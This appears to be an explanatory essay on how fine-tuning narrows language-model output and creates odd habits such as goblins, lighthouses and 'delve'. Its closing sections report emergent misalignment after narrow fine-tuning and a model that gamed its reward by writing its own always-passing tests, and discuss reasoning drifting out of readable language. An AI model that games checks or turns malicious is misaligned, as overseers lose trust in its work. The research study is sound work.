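Filtering a model's output can remove unusual answers over several generations of models, but fine-tuning can do so within one. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

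This is an example of mode collapse, in which a model's answers to the same prompt are more alike than people's. (Model collapse is a different problem, which comes from training on model output.) People favour 7 too, but only about 28% chose it in the studies Ansari cites.

GPT-4o did no better when the prompt stated the proportions. Asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its answers, but it never produced the requested mixture.

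Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's scores for its two most probable tokens differed by more than 14, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. Sampling at temperature T divides that difference by T. To get odds of 70 to 30, the difference would have to shrink to log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, which requires a temperature of about 14 / 0.85, or 17. OpenAI's maximum temperature is 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1.

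Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, without reasoning first, and repeated each question 50 times. They scored the spread of answers from 0 (always the same) to 1 (perfectly even). On English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT-5.1 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 0.78. Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.18 when the questions were in Chinese.

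### Before and after fine-tuning

Jang and colleagues compared three tuned models with their base models to find out where the problem comes from. They asked each model to answer randomly in given proportions, using five different sets of proportions. They then measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions requested and those produced. A model that always answers A when it should do so 70% of the time has a distance of 0.3. The table shows the average distances.

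| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable either, and all three did badly when there were five options with unequal proportions. Tuned Llama was better than its base model at the 70/30 split, but in every other comparison the tuned model was further from the target.

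In OLMo-2, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning. It reached 0.411 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so these figures don't show what any stage would do on its own.

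Extra training doesn't have this effect in general. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions more tokens than the Qwen base model but not instruction-tuned, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. In OLMo-2, making the parameter change from supervised fine-tuning a quarter larger raised the distance from about 0.32 to 0.41.

All the models in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so outside researchers usually can't run the same test on them.

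### Fiction becomes more uniform

Fine-tuning also narrows the range of a model's stories, which are a more common request than random numbers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off 3,353 human stories partway through and had four versions of OLMo 32B continue them, one from each stage of training. They compared the continuations with the original endings. The table shows results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

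| | Unevenness of topic changes | Variation in style between stories |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.105 | 1 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

The first column is high when a story stays with one subject for a while and then jumps to another, and low when it moves on by a similar amount with every sentence. The second column shows the variation in style relative to people's. The base model's style varied six times as much as people's, which is called over-dispersion and is the opposite of mode collapse. Supervised fine-tuning brought the variation close to the human level, and DPO then reduced it to well below that level.

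Li and colleagues also compared five continuations of the same opening by the same model. By the end of training, these varied only about 40% as much as the base model's did. This comparison doesn't expect one model to vary as much as a magazine's many authors, which may seem an unfair standard.

Emotion changed in a similar way. Conflict made up about 20% of sentences in the human endings, 47% in the base model's and 7.5% in the final model's. Neutral sentences made up 29% of the human endings, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's. Post-training seems to have overcorrected the base model's excess of conflict and shortage of neutral sentences. The final model is closer to people than the base model on conflict and about equally far from them on neutral sentences, so these percentages don't support Li and colleagues' claim that it ended up further away.

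The final model's continuations also varied little with the kind of story it was given. In the human endings, the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between *The New Yorker* and a free self-publishing site. In the model's continuations, that share differed by only 3.3 points across the three sources in the study.

The first step in the table partly reflects a change of prompt, because the base model received only the story, while the tuned versions also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the later versions seemed flatter.

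### What the reward does to probabilities

The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps explain why answers become more alike. Write p(y) for the starting model's probability of an answer y, r(y) for the answer's reward, and b for the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

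Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log [π(y) / p(y)]

The reward can go inside the logarithm, which gives the same quantity in another form:

−b Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/b))]

The values of p(y) exp(r(y)/b) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total turns them into a probability distribution. Apart from a constant, the expression is then −b times the KL divergence between π and that distribution. That divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible result is

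π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/b) / total

DPO is designed to get the same result without a separate reward model. *SAGE* (2026) points out that the reward multiplies the old probabilities, so training tends to make the likeliest answers even likelier and suppress those that were already improbable.

Now suppose that raters like familiar text, so that the reward includes a times the logarithm of the answer's original probability. Because exp(a log p(y) / b) is the same as p(y) to the power a/b, answers of equal quality end up with probabilities proportional to

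p(y)^(1 + a/b)

Three equally good answers might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a is twice b, the power is 3, and cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing these by their total of 0.16 gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. If the penalty is half as strong, the power is 5 and the first answer's probability is 0.92.

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. It is built into the model, so a user who samples at T = 1 still gets the narrower range.

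A modest preference can produce an extreme result. Suppose a base model gives 42 a probability of 5% and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 numbers. Raising these probabilities to a power of about 3.5 and rescaling them to total 100% would give 42 a probability of 78%. GPT-4o may have got its habit this way, but this can't be confirmed because OpenAI hasn't published the base model's probabilities or the ratings.

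### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters prefer familiar text, and call this preference typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of what raters like would include their preference for familiar text.

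Matching answers on correctness matters because probable answers are more likely to be right, and raters should prefer right answers. Matching doesn't rule out every other explanation, though, because a conventional answer may be clearer or better organised than an equally correct but unusual one, and a rater could reasonably prefer it for that.

Variety can disappear even if raters have no such bias. A rater who sees a single answer of 42 has no reason to score it low. Jang and colleagues note that when rewards apply to single answers, a model does best by repeating whichever answer scores highest. They suggest scoring groups of answers instead, though they haven't tested this.

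Neither explanation applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Yet the public description of Mistral's training mentions only supervised fine-tuning, and tuned Mistral was much further from the requested proportions than its base model. Supervised fine-tuning also moved OLMo-2 away from its targets by nearly as much as DPO did.

Other research attributes more of the loss of variety to training on preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. After post-training, answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

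These results are compatible if the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the examples. It uses the same objective as pretraining, so it should reproduce whatever variety the examples contain. If they give one polished answer to each question, the model learns to do the same. More varied examples can make its answers more varied, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that this kind of training can bring a model's variety closer to people's, whether it starts out too low or too high.

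### Does the KL penalty preserve variety?

The best possible result of training with a KL penalty gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give, because it multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential, which is never zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on this in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to write subtle errors into mathematical solutions and another to catch them, and they argue that the penalty keeps the first model from producing only a few kinds of error.

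But a probability above zero can still be tiny. For two answers A and B, the formula gives

π(A) / π(B) = [p(A) / p(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / b]

Suppose A and B start out equally probable and A's reward is higher by 1. With b = 1, A gets 73% of the probability the two share. With b = 0.2, it gets 99.3%, so B appears about once in 150 replies. With b = 0.1, B appears about once in 22,000 replies, too rarely for a user to notice that it was still possible.

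Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove the general version of this for strategies, meaning groups of solutions that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. However strong a fixed penalty is, a large enough reward gap between the best strategy and the next gives the best one nearly all the probability. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and then dropped suddenly, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the drop. They attribute it to the loss of alternative strategies that harder problems require.

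If A and B have the same reward, the formula keeps their original ratio, so in theory training shouldn't favour either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that actual training often does. In a simplified version without a penalty, the score of each answer changes at a rate of

(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

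Suppose A and B are correct answers with a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and C is a wrong answer with a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8. A's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10, and B's at 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. A's score rises faster only because A was more common to begin with, and its advantage grows as it becomes more common.

Sinha and colleagues say this makes collapse inevitable, but their equation predicts a weaker effect when the good answers are equally good. As C disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and both rates shrink towards zero, so A pulls ahead more and more slowly. If all the answers had the same reward from the start, nothing would change apart from random fluctuations in training.

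The effect appeared in an experiment on a grid with four equally good regions. A standard method mostly settled on one region, while a version that divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred found all four. According to the paper, a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning.

The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as preventing collapse. The penalty guarantees that no answer disappears completely, but it preserves useful variety only if differences in reward are small compared with the penalty's strength and training gets close to the theoretical optimum. It also can't protect variety from raters' preference for familiar text, because that preference is part of the reward.

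### Describing answers instead of sampling them

A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to describe the other answers and how common they should be. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the requested proportions instead of producing one answer at a time, the average distance between its description and those proportions was 0.03. When they asked for single answers, the distance was at least 0.43 with each of eight prompts, including two that called for step-by-step work.

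That test made describing easy because the prompt had already stated the proportions. A survey is a better test. GPT-4o answered 100 Pew Research Center questions as each of 100 imaginary Americans with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and political party. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. When GPT-4o instead estimated the overall percentages in a single reply, the distance was 0.22.

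GPT-4o answered each repeated combination of person and question 50 times, and in 57% of these combinations it gave the same answer every time. Many people fit each description, and they would disagree with one another, even though any one of them might be just as consistent as GPT-4o. Using the characteristics of actual survey respondents didn't help either, with a distance of 0.48.

GPT-4o may have read some of Pew's results during pretraining, which would make its estimates more accurate than they would be for a new question. But that knowledge didn't help when it answered as individuals. One likely reason is that estimating the percentages takes a single answer, so a model that concentrates on its best answer can still get it right, while answering as many individuals requires answers that vary as people's do.

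Verbalized Sampling, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper of that name, uses this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then having software pick one using those probabilities. The method needs no retraining, and in Jang and colleagues' comparison it estimated survey results about as well as their own prompt.

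Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using questions that have many. The table shows the percentage of possible answers each method found when the model could give up to 100 answers.

| | Asking for all answers | Original Verbalized Sampling prompt |
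|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 77.6% |

The two prompts also differed in other ways. When the rest of the wording was the same, adding probabilities raised Llama's coverage slightly and changed GPT-4o's by between −6 and +1 percentage points. These questions test how many answers a model can list, but a method could do better at matching how often people give each answer.

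Some uses need a separate reply from each imaginary person rather than a single list. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This reduced the distance between the replies and the survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect on the variety of answers.

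### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different companies' models may settle on answers so similar that using several of them restores little variety. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. To compare the answers, the researchers turned each one into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction.

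When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case.

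Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity between models are unclear, but could include shared data or training on other models' output. They also had 25 people rate each answer in a set. Reward models matched these ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two similarly good answers was better. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent such a disagreement, so training on its scores may favour one group's taste.

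Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues give the scores for answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference. But two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a length, even if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

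Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program decided which ideas were different. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is about two to three times as large, so the shared subject explains only part of the similarity.

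The two papers also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues report that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label the comparisons in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers contained more than one comparison. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. These figures disprove the claim about two groups, but they also make the answers look more concentrated.

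Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. When they reworded the request to ask for an unexpected image, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoided clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were any good.

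Neither paper compares the models with people. People have likened time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and if 80% of people would also choose that comparison, the models are only reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three of the requests, but left those answers out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

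## How does fine-tuning create habits that are rare in human writing?

People also compare time to a river, but some other habits of chat models are very rare in human writing, such as mentioning goblins when explaining a bug or writing about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. Training that makes likely answers likelier can't easily explain these habits, because they were unlikely to begin with.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring although the context gives little reason for it. To show that a model has one, researchers need to count the expression across many answers and compare its frequency with that in human writing of the same kind, since a word like "lighthouse" is naturally more common in stories than in tax advice.

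### The goblins

OpenAI first noticed in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that ChatGPT was using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked the people investigating to check for those two words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time, and the company looked for a cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

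Most of the mentions came from a single setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" instructed the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

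The parts of the instruction that OpenAI published don't mention goblins. But during reinforcement learning, the model received a reward for sounding nerdy. OpenAI compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, this reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the reward was.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This is plausible because a model uses the same parameters to compute token scores for every prompt. If training adds 2.3 to a rare token's score whatever the prompt, the token becomes about ten times as likely. Mentions might then rise from 2 to 20 per 100 answers with the Nerdy instruction, and from 2 to 20 per 10,000 without it. The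 second increase is much smaller in absolute terms, but it affects nearly all of ChatGPT's users.

Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A later model can learn a habit from these examples even if training no longer rewards it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5, as well as too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since mentions of these creatures fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 but rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality.

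GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company has since removed the reward and filtered the training data. As a stopgap, it gave GPT-5.5 a written instruction in Codex to avoid irrelevant goblins and other creatures. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check it without the rewards and the training data. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. A stronger test would be to train the same model again without the reward, which OpenAI doesn't report doing.

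### When a habit spreads

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent experiment that gives some idea of when a habit appears only under the system prompt it was learned with. The researchers had a small model answer 10,000 ordinary requests as a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins. For example, its answer to a question about the time in Perth cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then fine-tuned copies of two small models on these answers, each under a different system prompt, and tested every copy under its training prompt and others. The table shows how often the answers mentioned goblins.

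| System prompt in training | Same prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Average of three more distinctive prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Zhao and colleagues think a chat model has a default character, the helpful assistant, that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes this character would therefore change all the model's answers, while training under a prompt for another character would mainly change that character's answers. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Across four habits and 15 prompts, habits trained under prompts that moved the activity further stayed more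 closely tied to those prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

In one experiment, researchers replaced parts of a tuned model's internal activity with activity from the model before tuning. Habits that had spread across system prompts depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same under every prompt, while habits that hadn't spread depended more on the system prompt itself.

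One of the prompts imitated OpenAI's Nerdy personality, and models that learned to mention goblins under it mostly did so only under that prompt. This result may seem to conflict with OpenAI's account because OpenAI reported relative increases. Ordinary answers mention goblins so rarely that even a rate of 0.4% could be a large relative increase. Another possible reason is in the last row of the table. Once a model had learned about goblins without a system prompt, training under a character made them common everywhere. If the general training data for OpenAI's later models already contained goblins from earlier ones, the habit could have spread in the same way.

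The experiment is quite unlike what happened at OpenAI. It used supervised fine-tuning on small models, and every training example contained a goblin, while OpenAI's reward only tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Some language models often put lighthouses in their stories, and nobody has identified a reward that explains this. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five prompts asking for a story, such as "Write a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, 51.2% contained "lighthouse" and 26.5% contained the name "Elias". Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

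The words aren't common in fiction generally, even though the four models that use them come from different developers. The table shows how many times some of them occur per million words, including in the stories used to post-train OLMo 3.

| | Models' stories | Contemporary novels | OLMo 3's post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
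| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because the models used them so often. That choice guarantees some gap, but it hardly explains one of 900 to 1 for Elias. The words are also rare in the web text used to pretrain OLMo 3. In its post-training data, 3,053 of 78,958 stories (just under 4%) contain at least one of them. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

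Many of the other stories in that data are fan fiction about well-known characters, or contain adult material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches a model to avoid both, which would favour the few stories that are safe and generic. A fairly small preference could be enough. Suppose a model starts out writing lighthouse stories 4% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength b, as in the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, the best possible result is a share of 88% if these stories score higher than the rest by 5.2 times b:

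(0.88 / 0.12) / (0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 176 ≈ exp(5.2)

With b = 0.1, that is a reward difference of only 0.52. But nobody has measured how mentions of lighthouses affect OLMo's rewards, and Hamilton and Mimno leave the question to future work.

Hamilton and Mimno found the stories that contain the words, but they did not show that those stories cause the habit. That would require removing the stories, repeating the training and checking whether the model stops using Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* later describes their study as an "end-to-end attribution" of the habit to its source documents, and Hamilton and Mimno write at one point that OLMo 3 learns the words from these 3,053 stories. Both descriptions claim more than the study showed. The training data for the three commercial models is not public, so outside researchers cannot even search it for such stories.

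### A preference the base model already had

A small dataset might also have a large effect because it strengthens something the model learned in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by fine-tuning a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics in the test, such as time and nostalgia, or used the images that the model later used most. The tuned model still used one image clearly more often than any other for four of the five topics.

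The researchers then added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. If the metaphor used the image the model already used most for that topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its later metaphors for the topic. If it used the model's sixth most common image, the image appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model didn't pick up comparisons with food, such as calling time a sandwich, from one example, but five to seven copies were enough for it to pick up an implausible metaphor for time.

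A habit seems to need much less training when the base model already tends towards it. Fortier and colleagues go further and conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their own result with repeated examples shows that this is too strong, and Zhao and colleagues taught models to mention goblins with thousands of examples.

The lighthouses may be such a case. Elias is rare in the pretraining text, but that doesn't rule it out, because Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that an image's frequency in pretraining text doesn't by itself predict whether a model will favour it. This also makes the explanation harder to test, since word counts may not reveal a latent preference. One could test it by having OLMo's base model write a few thousand stories and counting the lighthouses.

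### Delve, nuanced and Elara

Chat models also overuse particular words, of which "delve" is the best known. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. "Underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the tuned model's, while "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these were also significantly more common in its text than in the real second halves.

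Juzek and Ward tested whether human ratings could be responsible by showing people pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one with many of these words and one with few. The 400 participants came from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters from the Global South. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. People preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

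That is close to a coin toss, but training can magnify a small preference. Preference training commonly treats the odds that a rater picks one text over another as the exponential of the difference in their rewards. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 then correspond to a difference of 0.096. With b = 0.1, training for this reward would multiply the odds of the wordier version by

exp(0.096 / 0.1) ≈ 2.6

With a penalty one fifth as strong, it would multiply them by more than 100.

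This probably still can't account for the biggest increases. The abstracts in each pair differed in several words, so each word's share of the preference is smaller. People chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Perhaps they had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), suggests that raters may treat "delve" differently for a similar reason. The base model's figure for "nuanced" is based on only one or two occurrences, so the word's 84-fold increase is very uncertain.

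It isn't clear why raters would like these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that someone skimming an unfamiliar text may take them as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chat models existed. Others have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' own dialects of English, but follow-up work hasn't confirmed this.

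Names and stock phrases in fiction show even larger gaps. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma-3-12b used "Elara" in creative writing 85,513 times as often as people do. But the human baseline for single words is general text, where any character's name is rare. The figures for phrases are more informative because their baseline is fiction. Gemma used "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" together, as in a heart hammering against someone's ribs, 1,192 times as often as people did. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

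### Reasoning that people can't read

Some text drifts away from human writing even though nobody prefers the result. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning in which a program checks only the final answer. If a model first writes some reasoning and then an answer, its expected reward is

Σ P(reasoning) × P(right answer | reasoning)

where the sum runs over everything it might write as reasoning. Suppose plain English and a garbled shorthand both lead to the right answer 80% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.8 however often the model uses the shorthand. If the shorthand works 81% of the time, the reward favours it. Supervised fine-tuning on readable reasoning is different because it scores every token, so a model that switches to shorthand does worse.

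*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects examples of the unusual language that fine-tuning can produce. During an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5's private reasoning included the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, mixed English and Chinese. Its developers found that penalising this made the text more readable but hurt performance. Bilingual people also mix languages, though, so this habit may be less unusual than it looks.

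The text that users see can become hard to read too. People call the compressed English of Claude and other coding agents "Claudish". For example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, made a program that translates Claudish into plain English, and his post about it had over a million views, according to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. Sullivan and Koller count Claudish as a case of the same drift. That is plausible, but they give no direct evidence about how Claude acquired the style.

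In one theory, researchers measure a model's drift from human language by KL divergence, with the human distribution first. They prove that supervised fine-tuning limits this drift, while rewarding only correct answers sets no upper limit on it. They also prove that capping the drift always lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and they infer that it may not be possible to keep reasoning readable without hurting performance. This would matter for safety, because developers read a model's reasoning to see what it intends to do.

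The proof supports that conclusion less than it may seem to. Suppose people get a sum right 90% of the time, and a model that writes perfect English gets it wrong once in 100 tries. The KL divergence, counting only the answers, is 0.14. If the model improves until it is wrong once in a million tries, the divergence rises to 1.06, and it rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. By this measure, a model drifts from human language just by making fewer mistakes than people, even if every word remains clear. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that, in that case, correct answers to very hard problems would have to follow faulty human reasoning, but a model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words.

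Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers or supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

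Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Before training, it submitted a correct answer for about 61% of them, though it often kept writing afterwards and lost the credit. Llama did so for only 8%, so it had to learn new ways of reasoning, and its language may have changed too. After reinforcement learning, separate runs of Llama were also worse at following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each run changed in a different way.

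With only three models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The models are also tiny, no people read their reasoning, and their text never became as strange as GPT-5's. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a base model already has and changes the model as little as possible. If so, drift should be rare. Sullivan and Koller agree about familiar tasks and expect drift only on new ones.

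Researchers also disagree about whether strange reasoning means anything. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of a model's reasoning considerably reduced performance, so the model may have been using them. But the removal also gives the model an input unlike any in its training, which could reduce performance somewhat even if the missing words meant nothing.

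### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can also change answers to unrelated questions, as when the model trained on insecure code began to produce answers that expressed a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, after a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect with another of that group's datasets, 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these conversations with a fixed system message, such as "The session number is 849172." They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, with and without that message, and measured how many answers were misaligned, meaning broadly at odds with the helpful and harmless behaviour developers aim for.

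| System message in training | Same message | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| "You are a homunculus…" | 67.0% | 27.7% |

A model fine-tuned to give bad financial advice in session 849172 also became malicious on other subjects and in other sessions, which a person would be unlikely to do. Every training example contained the session number, so the model had no reason to connect its new behaviour with it. The effect spread least when the character in the training examples was a homunculus, which is far from the usual assistant, as Zhao and colleagues' theory predicts.

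*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes the earlier training that made the model safe. Erosion alone doesn't explain why the same training had no such effect when users had asked for insecure code, but Marks and colleagues' persona view does. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model that becomes a malicious character may also lose some of its safety training.

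Zhao and colleagues mostly prevented the spread by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system message. Misalignment fell to 2–5% under other prompts but stayed at about 60% or higher under the training message. So a model can learn a lesson without applying it everywhere, but ordinary fine-tuning does little to keep it narrow.

The same happens in reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B could earn full marks on programming problems either by solving them or by writing its own test that always passed. After reinforcement learning under a prompt describing it as an expert programmer, it cheated this way on 49.8% of problems. Under a prompt that told it not to cheat, it did so on 53.6%. A similar penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and preserved most of the improvement in accuracy.

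### Telling the causes apart

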